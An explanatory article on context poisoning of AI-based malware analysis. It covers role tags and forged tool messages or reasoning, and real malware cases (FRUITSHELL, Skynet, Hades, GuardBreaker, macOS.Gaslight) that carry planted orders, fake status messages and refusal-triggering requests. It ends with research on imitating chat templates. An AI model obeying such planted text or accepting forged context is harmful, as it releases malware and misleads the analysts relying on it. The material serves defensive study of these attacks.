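# Context poisoning of AI security analysis: planted text that a model takes for its own reasoning or for trusted context

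## What is context poisoning, and how does a model come to read an attacker's text?

Context poisoning is an attack on a language model, an AI program that responds to text with more text. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, corrupting what the model treats as established or trusted. A false note that an earlier check found nothing wrong may be enough, even if it contains no instructions.

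Security teams have exposed themselves to context poisoning by giving models suspicious files, source code and logs to read. They did so because reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code, is slow and repetitive. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the attempts to automate it. Analysts first used small dedicated models inside their tools, then automatic processors that could read decompiled code (machine instructions turned back into something like source code) and sometimes explain a whole program in seconds. By mid-2025, the largest general models were operating the analysts' tools themselves, in some set-ups with permission to run commands on a machine.

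Malware authors have long tried to hinder analysis by compressing or encrypting their programs, or by making them check for signs that someone is watching. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) distinguishes these tricks, which obstruct the examination of a program's machine code, from text aimed at a newer layer of analysis, in which software extracts the words from a file and sends them to a model. Real malware has carried such text since at least January 2025.

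### One script's path through the pipeline

In an invented, harmless example, a company's mail filter holds back an attachment, a forty-line script that sorts holiday photographs into folders by date. The script's author wrote a comment at the top explaining that the camera's clock ran an hour slow in Portugal. Comments are notes for human readers, and a computer running the script skips them.

The filter passes the script to an analysis pipeline, the software that extracts material from a sample (the file under examination), gives it to a model and acts on the answer. A script is already text, so the pipeline can take all of it. From a compiled program, it would extract the readable runs of characters, such as error messages and web addresses, and perhaps some decompiled code. The remark about Portugal goes to the model with the rest of the script. There is no reason to remove it, since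 comments and names often reveal a good deal about what a file is for.

Next the pipeline wraps the extracted text in its scaffold, a fixed set of instructions, markers and status messages. The scaffold describes the job, lists the verdicts the model may give (malicious, benign or undecided) and reports that extraction finished normally after forty lines. The pipeline also adds the analyst's question, which is whether the attachment is safe to release.

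The software then joins everything into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence is the model's context, all the text it has before it when it produces its next word. From the context the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far and xₙ₊₁ is the next one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. For the photograph script, the output is a short explanation and the word "benign". Ordinary code finds that word, and the mail filter releases the attachment.

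Everything to the right of the bar can affect the result, and the script's author chose some of it. This is usually useful, because the note about the camera does help to explain an odd line that adds an hour to each date. But the calculation has no separate places for the analyst's question and the file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies this as the root of the problem and writes that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'".

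The title refers to an old attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sees a similar flaw in databases and language models, in that instructions and data share a channel. David C agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison gives people false confidence. Programmers can close the hole in a database by enforcing the boundary between commands and data, because the database engine processes them differently, but a language model has no such boundary to enforce.

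### Roles, authority and the model's own reasoning

However, developers do mark the parts of the sequence. They train models on conversations in which every message has a role, which labels the source of its text. Role tags, made of special marker tokens, show the model which role each stretch of text belongs to. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the tags for the company's openly downloadable gpt-oss models. Each message opens with a start marker and a header that names the role, then another marker introduces the content, and a last one closes the message.

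Harmony has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool (the output of a program the model has called). Assistant messages also have a channel, which separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. If the photograph pipeline used this format and let the model fetch the file with a tool call, the context would look roughly like this.

| Stretch of text, in order | Role | Who chooses the words |
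|---|---|---|
| General settings | system | The model's provider |
| Scaffold: the job, the possible verdicts, the tools | developer | The pipeline's builder |
| The analyst's question | user | The analyst |
| Reasoning that the file is needed, then a request for it | assistant | The model |
| Status line: extraction finished, forty lines | tool | The pipeline's builder |
| The script, with its comment | tool | **The script's author, who may be an attacker** |
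| Reasoning about what the code does | assistant, reasoning channel | The model |
| Explanation and verdict | assistant, final channel | The model |

The attacker controls only one row, but it is well placed. It has the same tag as the genuine status line just above it and sits between stretches of the model's own reasoning. Many simpler pipelines paste the file directly into the user's message, below the question, so the analyst's words and the attacker's words share a tag.

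Harmony ranks roles by authority in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, and the model should follow the higher role when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, is stricter about the lower roles and gives no authority to tool messages, quoted text or the assistant's own earlier messages. If a tool message contains an instruction, the model should treat it as information about the text it came from. In one example, which is similar to a security verdict, a developer asks whether a quoted comment is spam. The comment includes a statement to any language model reading it that it is not spam, but the model should still answer yes.

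This is the intended behavior, and OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully match it. The rule also has an exception that matters for code: a user can give a file authority. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files and relevant comments. A model that analyzes malware has to treat the same kind of comment only as evidence, so the right treatment depends on the task and can't be determined from the text alone.

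A model's own reasoning is the part of the context it has most cause to rely on. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text is often hidden from the user. For the photograph script, it might record that the code reads dates, creates folders and never opens a network connection. Those sentences become part of the context from which the model produces its verdict. In Harmony, the software passes the reasoning back in while the model is still calling tools, so that the model can continue from where it stopped, and discards it once the model has given a final answer.

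*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what the tags are supposed to convey. Text under the tool tag comes from outside, and the model should use it without obeying it. Text under the reasoning tag is the model's own, and the model should trust it and act on its conclusions. This seems slightly at odds with the *Model Spec*, which gives the assistant's messages no authority, but the two are consistent if authority means the right to give orders. A chain of thought has no right to overrule the analyst, but the model could never reach a verdict if it doubted every line of its own reasoning. An attacker whose text is accepted as reasoning therefore doesn't need authority to influence the verdict.

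### Prompt injection and the guises of planted text

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is any attack in which text from an untrusted source changes what a language model does. NIST classifies these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, such as a web page or a document, and the main user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. Someone who writes a malicious file is in the same position as the applicant. They never interact with the model directly, because the analysts submit the file themselves.

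Suppose an attacker takes over the photograph script, rewrites it to copy saved passwords to a remote server, and replaces the comment about Portugal with text meant for a model. The attacker can present that text in several ways.

The crudest form of planted text is an open order. A comment tells any AI reading it to abandon its task or report a particular result, with no attempt to hide that the instruction comes from outside. A model that followed the *Model Spec* would give the order no authority and would treat it only as information, and as a reason to suspect the file.

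A forged tool message imitates the scaffold or the system around the model instead of giving an order. For instance, it may contain text that looks like the end of the sample, followed by a fake pipeline notice about the state of the scan. The real status line and the script both arrive under the tool tag, so the model can't use the tag to tell where the pipeline's text ends and the file's begins. The rule about authority also helps less here, because it only makes the model treat instructions in a file as information, and the attacker is supplying false information.

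Forged reasoning imitates the model's chain of thought. The comment reads like notes the model might have written after going through the code, and reaches the conclusion the attacker wants. A model that mistakes the notes for its own treats them as reasoning to continue rather than an outsider's claim to evaluate. The tag above the text still marks it as tool output, but Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of text largely by its style.

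Forged tool messages and forged reasoning are context poisoning as defined at the start. An undisguised instruction to the model is ordinary prompt injection. Planted text can combine the two. For example, the security company ESET mentions malicious software packages in which another firm, Socket, found fake system instructions, which tell the model what to do and are falsely presented as coming from the system.

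### What the attacker wants

The attacker's obvious goal is a benign verdict. The pipeline then lets the file through, and the log records that it was examined. NIST would class this as an integrity attack, which makes a system produce the output the attacker wants instead of an accurate one.

Other attackers may aim only to keep the model from giving a verdict. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, so planted text on a forbidden subject can trigger a refusal before the model reaches the malicious code. The safety feature is then working roughly as intended, but in response to text that nobody involved in the analysis asked about.

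A run can also fail even if the model doesn't refuse. NIST describes injected text that makes a model return nothing, or format its output so badly that the software depending on it fails. A pipeline that expects one of three words in a fixed place then gets an error. Injected text can also make the model do a long, pointless task before it answers, or mislead the model into treating one of its tools as forbidden.

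An attacker can also cut an analysis short, so that it appears to finish but covers only part of the file. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. ESET describes an attempt to fill that window with tens of thousands of repetitions of one phrase, so that the model could not practically reach the harmful code after them. An oddly structured file may have a similar effect if the extraction software truncates it. An attacker may also forge a notice that the sample has ended, which takes far fewer words and works if the model treats the notice as the real end of the file.

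NIST classifies attacks that stop a system from giving useful answers as availability attacks. How useful they are to a malware author depends on the pipeline. Some software may treat a missing answer as a clean result. A pipeline that fails closed, as ESET recommends, runs further checks after a refusal, an error or a missing answer, so the attacker gains little more than a delay. A delay can still help the attacker, and ESET also expects attempts to steer automated analysis into steps that wait for a human reviewer. If the model can run tools, planted text might also lead it to launch the program it was supposed to inspect.

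### A term with several meanings

"Context poisoning" has no settled definition. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the term for lasting changes in the behaviour of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The attacker causes these changes by getting instructions into the agent's memory, or into a conversation whose earlier messages the agent keeps reading. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, covers memory and context poisoning in a single entry. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), OWASP warns about agents that carry untrusted input from one task to the next.

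Not every definition requires persistence. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes "short-term context poisoning", in which text in a place such as a calendar invitation's title affects Google's Gemini assistant for one session and triggers a single malicious action. *Memory and context poisoning*, a training page from the security vendor Snyk, emphasizes persistence but covers a wider range of material, including conversation summaries, messages from other agents, and documents that a system retrieves from a collection before it answers. NIST uses a separate term, "knowledge base poisoning", for planting something in such a collection.

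These usages differ over how long the effect lasts, and none of them depends on whether the planted text is disguised. For the analysis of a suspicious file, disguise is a more useful test than duration, because a forged status line can mislead the model in a single run, after which the pipeline may discard the whole context. Duration matters when the pipeline saves the model's conclusions and supplies them to later runs.

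Context poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the text a model learns from, before anyone uses the model. Training-data poisoning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers unwanted behaviour whenever it appears later. Context poisoning doesn't change the weights, so if the pipeline clears its context between samples, the planted text no longer affects the model when it reads the next file.

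Jailbreaking is harder to separate, and specialists have argued over how to classify it. Usually, a user persuades a model to ignore its developer's restrictions and provide something it should refuse. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Commenting on an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he called it a mistake to classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts it under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks, but also lists it as a technique available to an indirect attacker.

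The difference in purpose is fairly clear when the text is planted in malware. No developer forbids a model to call a file benign, so an attacker who wants that verdict has no restriction to get around. An attacker who wants the model to refuse needs the developer's restrictions to work.

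## What have malware authors written for AI to read?

The oldest known malware with a message for AI is FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025. It is a reverse shell, a program that makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker's and run commands sent from it. The author wrote it in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, and disguised the connection details with variables named after fruit.

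Fetterman, of Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, points out a two-line comment at the top of the script. In it, the malware's author tells language models that they needn't analyze the file and describes the script as a harmless generator of prime numbers, though it contains no code for generating them. The author's intent is unusually clear because comments have no effect on the victim's machine and can only influence whatever reads the file.

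The comment is half order and half description, and the description may be more useful to an attacker. Even a model that ignores every instruction in a file can reasonably use a programmer's description of what the code does, such as the remark about Portugal in the photograph script. But this description is easy to check, because a model that looks for the prime numbers won't find any.

Other malware authors copied the comment. Someone had uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products at once. Over the next fifteen months, Fetterman found the same words in nine more scripts and attributed them to at least four separate actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so people must at some point have chosen to paste the comment into unrelated code. Some of that code is simple, but the comment also appears in ROZESHELL, Talos's name for a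 more advanced collection of scripts.

The copying shows that the comment appealed to other attackers, but not that it works. Adding two lines takes little effort, and an attacker who does so will rarely learn whether the lines changed a scanner's verdict.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group later reported that attackers were using FRUITSHELL in the wild. Its researchers said the malware's prompts were "meant to bypass detection or analysis by LLM-powered security systems", which again states their purpose. The Cyber Express' *AI Malware Detected in the Wild as Threats Evolve*, which quotes the researchers, also reports that roughly a third or more of the security tools on VirusTotal detected each sample Google listed. The malware was therefore far from invisible, but these rates don't measure the comment's effect. Antivirus products that match known patterns of code don't interpret messages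 to a language model, and the rates don't separate these products from any that use one.

### Skynet and the question of who was first

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. Text inside it suggests that its author called it Skynet, which is also the name of a much older network of hijacked computers. The program checks details such as the computer's manufacturer, network adapter addresses and running processes for signs that it is on a virtual machine, as it might be in an analyst's lab. It seems half-finished, since it tries to read a private key used for logging in to other computers but only prints what it finds instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thought it might be an isolated component or a test.

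Skynet's planted text is a string that the compiled program constructs in memory, so a model would see it only if the pipeline extracted or decompiled it. The author asks the model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator working through the code line by line, and reply with a set phrase reporting that it has detected no malware. The author requests this phrase as a sign that the model has understood, which isn't strictly a verdict, but a pipeline that searched the reply for those words could still treat it as one.

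Check Point Research tested the text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The researchers made sure that o3 had no access to anything it could damage, then had it examine the code. It continued the analysis and never gave the requested reply. An identical test with GPT-4.1 ended similarly. Check Point Research concluded that the text had probably not come close to working. The researchers don't say how often they repeated either test, and both models date from April 2025, so the tests show only that the text failed against two models of that time.

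Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the company's shorter account, argues that the string was written for an AI and not for a human analyst, and the wording leaves little doubt. It is less clear whether the malware's author seriously planned to evade one. Check Point Research could only speculate that the motive was practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the variable that holds the string has an obscene name directed at AI, which fits a personal statement at least as well as practical interest. De Bruin, who heads a security consulting unit at Check Point, told the site that the work was definitely not of the standard expected from a state.

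Check Point Research and Talos both describe their find as a first. Check Point Research called Skynet the "first attempted proof-of-concept", while Fetterman calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type. Both claims can be true if Check Point Research was the first to report such an attempt and FRUITSHELL is the older sample. *Fruitshell*, a page from ThreatCluster, a service that tracks security reports, dates the name's first appearance in its sources to 5 November 2025. That was more than four months after Check Point Research published its article, so the company probably had no public account of FRUITSHELL to compare with Skynet. An even older sample could still be unnoticed in someone's collection.

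### Text meant to make a model refuse

The planted text in FRUITSHELL and Skynet was meant to make the malware seem harmless. By June 2026, some malware authors were also trying to make the model refuse to analyze it.

The change appeared in a campaign associated with the names Hades and Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread malware through software packages. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from a public collection and build into their own work, so one malicious package can reach many organizations. Two security companies, Socket and StepSecurity, examined the campaign, and ESET summarizes their findings.

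Socket found packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, that contained a harmful JavaScript program. The attackers had placed fake system instructions before the program, along with text on subjects that AI companies' policies forbid. StepSecurity found a blunter instruction for any model parsing the file to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean.

These messages have conflicting aims, since a model that refuses to continue can't also report that a package is clean. The attackers may have expected scanners to react differently, or they may have collected tricks without thinking much about how they would combine. Either is plausible, because adding such messages takes so little effort.

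Ferreira (2026), *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, goes further than the security companies' findings as ESET relates them. Its full headline states as fact that the planted text triggers safety mechanisms and that scanners therefore skip the harmful code. To show this, someone would need to run a scanner on one of the packages, see it stop, and run it again without the planted text. ESET's summary covers only what Socket and StepSecurity found in the files and mentions no such comparison.

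At least one kind of analysis identified the packages as malicious despite the planted text, but the text may still have prevented others from doing so. If a scanner stopped early and its owner treated the missing answer as a clean result, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The public record of planted text comes from files that someone eventually recognized as malicious, so it may leave out the most successful examples.

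ESET made its own discovery in a more targeted attack, carried out in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group it describes as aligned with Russia. Early in the attack, the group used a script in VBScript, another Windows scripting language, to download and install MATCHBOIL, a loader unique to the group that brings in further malware. The attackers had included a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon in a comment in the script. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

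UAC-0099's request can work even if the model correctly recognizes it as part of a file, because it only has to trigger a safety mechanism that reacts to the subject. Skynet's order, by contrast, had to deceive the model into accepting a new task. Some systems may also have a separate filter that blocks a forbidden subject before the model can assess where the text came from.

GuardBreaker is stronger evidence of serious intent than Skynet, because an established group, UAC-0099, put the comment in a script it used against a real target. ESET also points out that the group's other recent attacks checked for IDA and Wireshark, tools that analysts use to examine programs and network traffic. ESET infers from this that the group had considered that the target's defenses might include an AI system. That is plausible, though the group could have added the comment just in case, without knowing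 anything about those defenses.

ESET doesn't report testing the comment on a scanner. Markovic (2026) covered the discovery on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, and called the comment an attempt to manipulate safety filters. That was a more careful description of its effect than Ferreira had given for Hades.

### The Talos survey

Individual discoveries give little idea of how common planted text is. Fetterman's survey, which Talos published in October 2026, covers 84 distinct samples collected from January 2025 through July 2026. Talos sorts them into four families of related malware, called FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

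The 84 samples are not 84 separate inventions, since one family can contain many versions of much the same program. Adding the other cases to the total could count some malware twice. None of the four families is called Skynet, Hades or GuardBreaker, but security companies often give the same malware different names.

Cadieux (2026) reports in *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter, that malware authors at all skill levels have adopted planted text. MANTLEMAZE is at the upper end. It abuses vulnerable drivers (flawed software that lets an operating system work with hardware) to disable a computer's security software from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Skynet was far less advanced and printed the data it stole on the screen. An author who can build something like MANTLEMAZE doesn't depend on the planted text and can treat it as one more layer of protection.

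Unlike the reports on Hades and GuardBreaker, the Talos survey also measured the effect of these techniques. The most effective ones moved the result in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of test runs. This laboratory result is evidence that planted text can work, but it doesn't show that any of the 84 samples got past a scanner at a real company.

### Open orders, forged messages and forged reasoning

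Most of these malware authors did not try to hide that they were outsiders addressing an AI model. The table sorts the planted text by how it is presented.

| Planted text | Where it sat | How it presents itself | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Comment at the top of a script | Open order with a false description | No analysis, or a benign verdict |
| Skynet | String in a compiled program | Open order | A reply reporting no malware |
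| Socket's find in the Hades campaign | Ahead of the harmful code in a package | Forged tool message, with text on forbidden subjects | Control of the analysis, or a refusal |
| StepSecurity's find in the same campaign | In a file that a scanner would parse | Open order | A report that the package is clean |
| GuardBreaker | Comment in a script | Open request on a forbidden subject | A refusal |

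Only the case Socket found clearly involves a false source. Fake system instructions count as a forged tool message because they imitate text from the software around the model, even though the attackers also use them to give orders. Other malware also contains forged tool messages, notably macOS.Gaslight, which targets Macs.

FRUITSHELL is harder to classify. Its author addresses AI openly instead of forging a source, but includes a false description meant to mislead the model about the file. If the model's analysis relied on the claim about prime numbers, the effect would be close to that of context poisoning, even if the order not to analyze the script failed.

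The five examples in the table give orders, make requests, describe the file or imitate the system. None contains forged reasoning, which is text written as if the model were thinking through the code.

The text that comes closest to sounding like a model is in the padded file that ESET mentions, a package on npm, the public collection of JavaScript packages. Its author repeated an enthusiastic expression of agreement that chatbots have become notorious for. But the phrase contains no conclusion about the code, and any other phrase of the same length would have padded the file just as well.

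PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE are harder to classify. Cadieux mentions an advanced technique called "template spraying", designed to trick specific language models, but doesn't say which family uses it. A template here usually means the arrangement of role tags used by a particular model, so the name suggests that an author scattered imitation tags through a file in the formats of several models. Such tags could introduce fake system instructions, fake tool output or fake reasoning, and only fake reasoning would appear to be the model's own words. Cadieux's description is too brief to show which of these the tags introduced. Forged reasoning in real malware is therefore unconfirmed, although these families may contain it.

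Talos's search method also limits what its survey can reveal about forged reasoning. Talos uses its own toolkit, CAIRN, which never downloads or runs the malware and works entirely from metadata (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). This metadata includes text that other tools have already extracted from a file, records of what the file did on an isolated test machine, and the labels antivirus products gave it. Up to 24 filters search this material for signs of AI. CAIRN then applies rules to the results, first to establish that something related to AI is present, then to find combinations that suggest real use, and finally to match the sample to a named family.

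One of the filters detects planted text by looking for words explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. It should work well on a comment like FRUITSHELL's. GuardBreaker's comment could be harder for it to catch, since a question about nuclear weapons need not mention AI or analysis. Other filters might catch some disguised text by accident. One of them looks for the syntax that models use to call tools alongside terms for offensive hacking, so it could catch a clumsy imitation of a tool call.

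Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language for a model to read it. An analyst who already knows what to look for can find it. But forged reasoning would look like ordinary notes about a program, and it wouldn't need to address an AI, because a model's private notes don't normally do so.

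## How does planted text pose as messages from the analysis tool?

The clearest example of forged tool messages is in malware that steals data from Macs. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a June report from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes 38 fake system messages in a 3.5-kilobyte block of text inside the program. Most of the program's other features are familiar from earlier Mac malware. It can copy browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS keeps passwords, and it lets its operator control the machine remotely through the messaging service Telegram.

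Many of the invented messages describe an analysis session breaking down, with expired access tokens (temporary passes that let software use a service), processes killed for lack of memory, a full disk and operations that keep failing. Others are fake warnings about injection vulnerabilities and problems supposedly found by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The messages average under a hundred characters, about the length of a log line.

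The malware's author enclosed the block in a Markdown fence, which marks off a stretch of text, and separated the messages with markers like those programmers use to show where data goes. SentinelLABS concluded that the fence and markers imitate the scaffold of an analysis pipeline, and that the author wanted a model to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it. The researchers chose the name Gaslight because the messages seem designed to make the model doubt its own session.

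SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned activity cluster, because Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it and a related sample under rule families that the researchers associate with North Korean malware.

Skynet and the Hades packages each relied on a single block or header. One error message might be a passing fault, but 38 make it look as if the session has been failing for some time. All 38 come from one place in one file, so the repetition adds no evidence. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a similar hazard in reverse engineering, where several tools display the same piece of a program and a model mistakes the repeated views for independent confirmation.

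### Why a false fact differs from an order

Suppose the photograph script contains a comment that looks like a notice from the pipeline, reporting that the disk filled up and extraction stopped halfway. If the model takes the notice as genuine, the sensible response is to tell the analyst that the file is incomplete and return "undecided". The model is still following the analyst's instructions as well as it can, but it is relying on false information about the session.

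A false status message gives the model a reason to stop that would be valid if the message were true. Ranking roles by authority gives little protection against this, because the message doesn't conflict with the analyst's request.

The model also has trouble checking the message. FRUITSHELL's claim about prime numbers was easy to test against the code, but a suspicious file doesn't show whether the analyst's disk is full, and the model's only information about the disk is text in its context. A model that calls several tools can receive a genuine notice that one of them has lost access or run out of memory, so Gaslight's messages of this kind aren't absurd in general. Some might still seem odd on inspection, since a model whose own access had expired would not be running.

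False status messages are also hard to filter. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways. A false status message may contain no order at all, and legitimate programs contain a lot of similar text. Some of this text has a real function even in Gaslight, which includes working code that handles an invalid Telegram token. A filter that flagged every mention of a bad token would flag a lot of ordinary software. A better filter might look for dozens of such messages inside an imitation scaffold, which few legitimate programs would contain, but it would miss attackers who planted text less conspicuously.

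Some evidence suggests that false facts can succeed where orders fail. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that explicit orders changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 "malicious" verdicts to "benign", while a coherent false account changed 30. That account described the file rather than the session, so the result makes Gaslight's approach more plausible but doesn't test it.

### No published trial of Gaslight's messages

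SentinelLABS examined Gaslight without running it and reports no trial of the 38 messages against a model. The imitation scaffold makes the researchers' account of what the author was apparently trying to do convincing, but their report doesn't establish whether the attempt would succeed. Check Point Research did test Skynet's order on two models and found that it failed.

Second-hand accounts disagree about whether the text fools analysis tools. Some credit SentinelLABS with finding that it fooled no production tool, but the SentinelLABS report contains no such finding. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, makes the opposite mistake by stating that the malware causes analysis models to misinterpret their task or abort it. Mascellino (2026), in *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt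 Injection to Evade AI Triage*, is more careful and describes the effect only as the malware author's aim.

Someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the site's static engines detected it. Like FRUITSHELL's detection rates, this doesn't measure the effect of the planted text. To measure that, researchers would need to compare runs with and without the text, as with Hades. They would also need to vary the scaffold, since nobody has shown that Gaslight's author had seen a real one.

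### Markers made of ordinary text

Gaslight's author could imitate a scaffold because many scaffolds consist of ordinary characters. A simple pipeline might put a row of dashes above and below the photograph script and tell the model that everything between the rows is data. If the script's author also used a row of dashes to separate the settings from the code, that row looks like the end of the data, and the rest of the script appears to be outside it. An attacker can add such a row on purpose.

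The sample can imitate the scaffold because it can contain any marker that the pipeline can write in ordinary text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection techniques, calls this kind of imitation "structural spoofing" and explains that text formatted like the scaffold is given the same authority as the scaffold.

Willison's *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023) responded to a training course, made with OpenAI, that recommended putting markers around untrusted text. He showed that text containing the same marker could mislead a model. The obvious remedy for this is to remove the marker from the input or choose a random one that the attacker can't guess. In his second example, the text used no markers but made the task look finished, and the model moved on to the attacker's request.

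A random marker at the end of the data prevents an attacker from copying that ending exactly when forging a tool message. But the attacker may not need an exact copy if the model accepts text that merely reads like the end.

Telling the model which text is data reduces unsafe proposals but does not eliminate them. Santos-Grueiro built programs containing text meant to make a model propose an unsafe action. Two models proposed it in 35 of 40 cases, and never in 40 clean cases. When the pipeline presented the programs' content only as data and kept the analyst's instructions separate, the models still proposed the action 15 times. The extraction software worked correctly throughout. Santos-Grueiro therefore distinguishes the origin of a record from the origin of its content, because a trustworthy tool can accurately record text that an attacker wrote.

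### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and SQL injection exploits a very similar confusion. Suppose a website lets people search for a customer by surname, and its software pastes whatever they type between two single quotation marks in a command. The apostrophe in O'Brien is the same character, so the database ends the name at "O" and treats "Brien" as part of the command. This usually causes an error, but an attacker can type text that the database will run as part of the command.

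One remedy is escaping, which means rewriting the troublesome character so that the database treats it as part of the name. A more dependable remedy is a parameterized query, in which the website's software sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. Because the two are kept separate, nothing in the surname can become an instruction. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and has since become rare on websites, after years of breaches led to better defaults.

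Escaping does not fully carry over to language models. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines prompts built with Handlebars, a tool for filling in web pages. Handlebars can escape untrusted text by changing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages. This changes angle brackets, for example, but leaves a plain-word label or a row of dashes alone. A developer who assumes that this also protects a prompt may leave the boundaries within the prompt unprotected.

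Better escaping rules would not solve the whole problem. A database command has an exact grammar, so a programmer can list every character that might end a value, such as a surname, early. No such list exists for a language model, which has learned from examples what scaffolds tend to look like and may accept an imperfect imitation. A model also has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterized query, whose contents the database always treats as data.

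Even a perfect boundary would leave part of the problem unsolved. Unlike a database, which can store a sentence without drawing any conclusion from it, a model that analyzes files is supposed to draw conclusions from what it reads. A false statement can therefore mislead the model even when the model correctly recognizes it as data, as the false accounts of a file in *ALIBI* suggest.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, so the people who build systems around them have to limit the damage. The comparison suits malware analysis quite well, because someone who writes a malicious file can't mark it as safe to release but may be able to trick the model into doing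 so.

### Imitations of a model's chat format

An attacker can also imitate the chat format, the arrangement of role tags that a model learned in training. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this in *ChatInject* on agents that read attacker-controlled text in tool call results. They compared ordinary planted instructions with the same instructions wrapped in an imitation of the model's own format, which made them look like system or user messages.

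Across six openly available models, the imitation raised the average attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel booking. On InjecAgent, which checks whether a model calls a tool the attacker chose, the average rose from 15.13 to 45.90 percent. Imitating a whole conversation, in which a fake user and a fake assistant gradually agree on the attacker's request, raised the InjecAgent average to 52.33 percent.

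Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 went from never following the planted instructions to following them in 57.3 percent of cases, while Grok-2's rate barely changed. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's format has less distinct role markers, so imitating them may have less effect.

An attacker often won't know which model will read a file. Chang and colleagues found that an imitation of one model's format could work on another, especially if the two formats were similar, and that it often worked on closed models whose formats are secret. Combining several formats also worked better than ordinary planted instructions on the three models tested. The "template spraying" mentioned in the Talos newsletter may be a similar technique. When Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in the imitated tags, the attack still worked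 better than ordinary instructions. A filter that removes only exact copies of known tags is therefore not enough.

Researchers later examined why the imitations are so effective. A genuine role tag normally includes a special token, a single entry in the model's vocabulary reserved for that purpose. The same characters can also be split into several ordinary tokens, like any other text, and a person reading the log sees no difference. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, note that some widely used software converts the characters into the special token even inside a tool result. The model then cannot distinguish the attacker's imitation from a real tag.

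Zhan and colleagues kept the characters the same and changed only how the software split them into tokens. The table lists the attack success rates for InjecAgent's tests of harmful tool calls.

| Model | Imitated tags become special tokens | Imitated tags stay ordinary text | Plain-word role labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
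| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

For the first three models, the attack worked mostly because of the special tokens. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, imitation tags made of ordinary text did worse than plain-word labels. Qwen3-8B, however, often accepted the false turn as real from its text alone. When Zhan and colleagues prevented it from reasoning first, the attack's success rate with ordinary-text tags fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent. Reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to accept the attacker's version of the conversation.

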